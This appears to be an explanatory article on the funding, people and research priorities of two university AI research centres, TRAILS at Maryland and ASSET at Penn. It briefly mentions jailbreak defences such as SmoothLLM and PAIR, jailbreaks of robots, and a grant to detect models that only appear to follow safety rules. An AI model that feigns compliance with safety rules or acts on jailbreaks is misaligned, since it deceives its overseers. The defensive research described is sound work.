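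Feizi, Huang and Andrew Wilson of New York University also share a $1.8 million DARPA award for research on language-model robustness. TRAILS publicizes the award but doesn't fund it. They want models to give stable answers when someone rephrases a prompt, to handle unfamiliar tasks, and to resist jailbreaks and other attacks. Feizi describes the goal as a "certifiable safety net". Rephrasing is one of the changes that erase-and-check's proof doesn't cover.

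Feizi also has a presidential early-career award worth $1 million over five years, according to the University of Maryland's *Feizi Receives $1M Award to Advance the Foundations of Reasoning AI Models*. Google gave him a research gift and cloud computing credits in January 2026. He is also part of a $7.5 million multi-institution project on the mathematics of AI, according to TRAILS's *News*.

Huang received a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy to build safeguards that distinguish models that follow safety rules from models that only appear to. She also co-leads safety tests that put AI models under simulated workplace pressure, which testers ran on a new multimodal model from Meta. Capital One supports Maryland's Center for Machine Learning.

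### How ASSET works

Penn Engineering founded ASSET in the summer of 2022. Its director, computer scientist Rajeev Alur, co-wrote *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report that calls for AI systems with safety guarantees as well as high accuracy. By late 2023, the center had more than 40 faculty members and 50 students, from fields including machine learning, robotics and formal methods.

Alur argues in the ASSET Center's *About ASSET* that trustworthiness depends on who has to trust the system. A patient whose device chooses drug doses may care most about safety, while a doctor may want to know the reasons for a diagnosis. The center made medicine its first focus, with workshops at Penn's medical school and a symposium in October 2023 that drew over 100 people.

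The first seed grants, which ASSET ran jointly with the medical school, attracted 18 applications. *Six Interdisciplinary Projects Receive Support from ASSET Center Seed Grants* (2024), by Penn writer Melissa Pappas, describes the six winners, two of which involve members of the robustness group. In one of these, Hassani and George Pappas joined pathologist Daniel Herman to build a language model that predicts which laboratory tests a patient needs and estimates its own uncertainty, so that a doctor can decide whether to follow the recommendation.

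Wong and surgeon Daniel Hashimoto are working on an AI assistant that labels areas safe or unsafe during an operation and explains why. Existing systems could help surgeons avoid mistakes such as injuring the bile duct, but surgeons tend to ignore unexplained warnings.

Alur also leads a larger medical project on breast cancer, heart attacks and sepsis. ARPA-H, the federal agency for advanced health research, is funding it with $7 million over four years, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Penn Researchers Seek to Develop More Accurate, Transparent AI Systems* (2024).

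### Amazon's fellowships

Amazon Web Services has funded four groups of ASSET doctoral students. It gave $700,000 for 10 students in 2023 and the same in 2024, according to the Computational Social Listening Lab's *Penn Engineering PhD Students Receive Amazon Funding to Advance Trustworthy AI* (2024). It then gave $840,000 for 12 students in each of 2025 and 2026. That makes 44 fellowships at $70,000 each, or about $3.1 million.

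Alexander Robey was in the first group of fellows. Fischler (2023), in *Amazon Provides Gift to 10 Penn Engineering PhD students*, describes Robey's research as making image models robust to changes in lighting, background and weather. Later that year, Robey published SmoothLLM and helped develop PAIR. The fellowship supported him rather than a particular project, so it probably contributed to this work, even though AWS announced it before the jailbreak papers existed. This link is closer than the one between TRAILS and Goldstein's watermark, which was finished before the institute's award began.

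ASSET has publicized SmoothLLM and the group's jailbreaks of robots, but its fellowships have since moved toward other subjects. None of the 12 projects in its descriptions of the 2026 fellows concerns jailbreaks. Shayan Kiyani, whom Hassani and Pappas advise, studies how to measure the uncertainty of generative AI and make decisions despite it. Cassandra Goldberg, Wong's student, studies how large models represent concepts. Other fellows work on AI agents, health records and code.

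AWS has some influence over the choice of subjects. In 2025 its Automated Reasoning group added two places reserved for research that combines logic with AI, as Alur explains in the ASSET Center's announcement. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, two Penn professors who advised some of the students, also had ties to the company as Amazon Scholars. None of this is evidence that Amazon has shaped any result. These ties would matter more if a student tested the security of Amazon's own AI products.

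### Two ways to organize the work

| | TRAILS | ASSET |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 2023 | 2022 |
| Base | Four universities, led by Maryland | Penn's engineering school |
| Main shared funding | $20 million over five years from NSF and NIST | About $3.1 million from AWS for fellowships, 2023 to 2026 |
| Typical recent award | $40,000 to $160,000 for a joint project | $70,000 for a doctoral student |
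| Main partners outside computing | Law, public policy, psychology, education | Medicine |
| Director in 2026 | Hal Daumé III | Rajeev Alur |

A federal institute can bring together people who would otherwise have little reason to meet. Amy McGovern, who directs another NSF institute, told FedScoop in *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* that awards of about $20 million lead universities to cooperate in ways that smaller grants can't. Her argument fits the copyright study, which needed psychologists and a law professor from two universities. It fits the main robustness papers less well, since six people at Maryland were enough to design the text watermark.

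ASSET has fewer institutions to coordinate than TRAILS, and its fellowships give students time to change direction, as Robey did. But it puts less emphasis on asking the public what AI should do. Its medical projects consult experts, mostly doctors, who won't always want the same thing as their patients.

### Students, start-ups and later careers

The universities say more about their grants than about where their former students and postdocs went. In The Science Coalition's *Dr. Soheil Feizi* (2025), Feizi says federal money lets him train students who go on to start companies, teach and advance the field. He has mentored more than 23 doctoral students and expects much of his $1 million presidential award to support students and postdocs.

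Robey's move to Carnegie Mellon is the clearest example from the Penn group, and he kept working with his former colleagues.

Two start-ups have links to TRAILS. Feizi is chief executive of RELAI, which works on improving AI agents after deployment, and has kept his Maryland professorship. Sander Schulhoff, one of the researchers on the public testing project, is co-founder and chief executive of Learn Prompting. Two examples are too few to show how often people move between the institute and companies.

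### Federal cuts and the 2028 deadline

Both directors were still in place in 2026. Daumé now also heads Maryland's campus-wide AI institute, and Broniatowski serves as deputy director of TRAILS.

TRAILS has so far kept its federal funding. By September 2025, less than halfway through the award, the government had committed $17.2 million, or 86% of the planned total, according to *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* on HigherGov, which tracks federal spending. Committed money has not necessarily been paid, and federal agencies can end grants early.

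TRAILS faced more political risk than a purely technical institute would have. FedScoop reports that the second Trump administration scaled back NSF grants and barred funding for research that conflicts with its agenda, including work on diversity and equity. According to its award summary, TRAILS would focus especially on "historically marginalized and minoritized groups".

The institute's public language has changed since then. In 2023, Maryland said that TRAILS would make AI development respond to ethics, human rights and communities "whose voices have previously been marginalized". The July 2025 announcement instead referred to innovation, competitiveness, human rights and "human flourishing". The timing suggests that the institute was responding to the new priorities, but doesn't prove it. The projects changed less, and both the 2025 and 2026 rounds included work with the public.

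The greater risk is that the award may not be renewed when it ends in May 2028. McGovern's institute, which studies AI for weather forecasting, lost its funding after one term, even though one of its seven universities had trained about 50 students. McGovern said the decision "destroys" the institute. NSF told FedScoop that it remained committed to AI institutes and might make further awards, depending on its budget.

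Other early institutes have done better. Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026) reports that NSF renewed one on optimization with $20 million through 2031, and also renewed one led by MIT. UT Austin's *UT Expands Research on AI to Support Breakthroughs* reports that a third, at the University of Texas at Austin, will also continue. Granted, which sells a grant-search service, adds that no competition for new institutes was open in September 2026, so renewal was the only way to get this kind of award.

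If TRAILS closes, Goldstein, Feizi and Huang could continue much of their robustness research with money from defense agencies, companies and foundations. The work with local governments, families and public health students would be harder to replace, because it depends more on the institute. ASSET's fellowships depend on a company that could stop funding them at any time.
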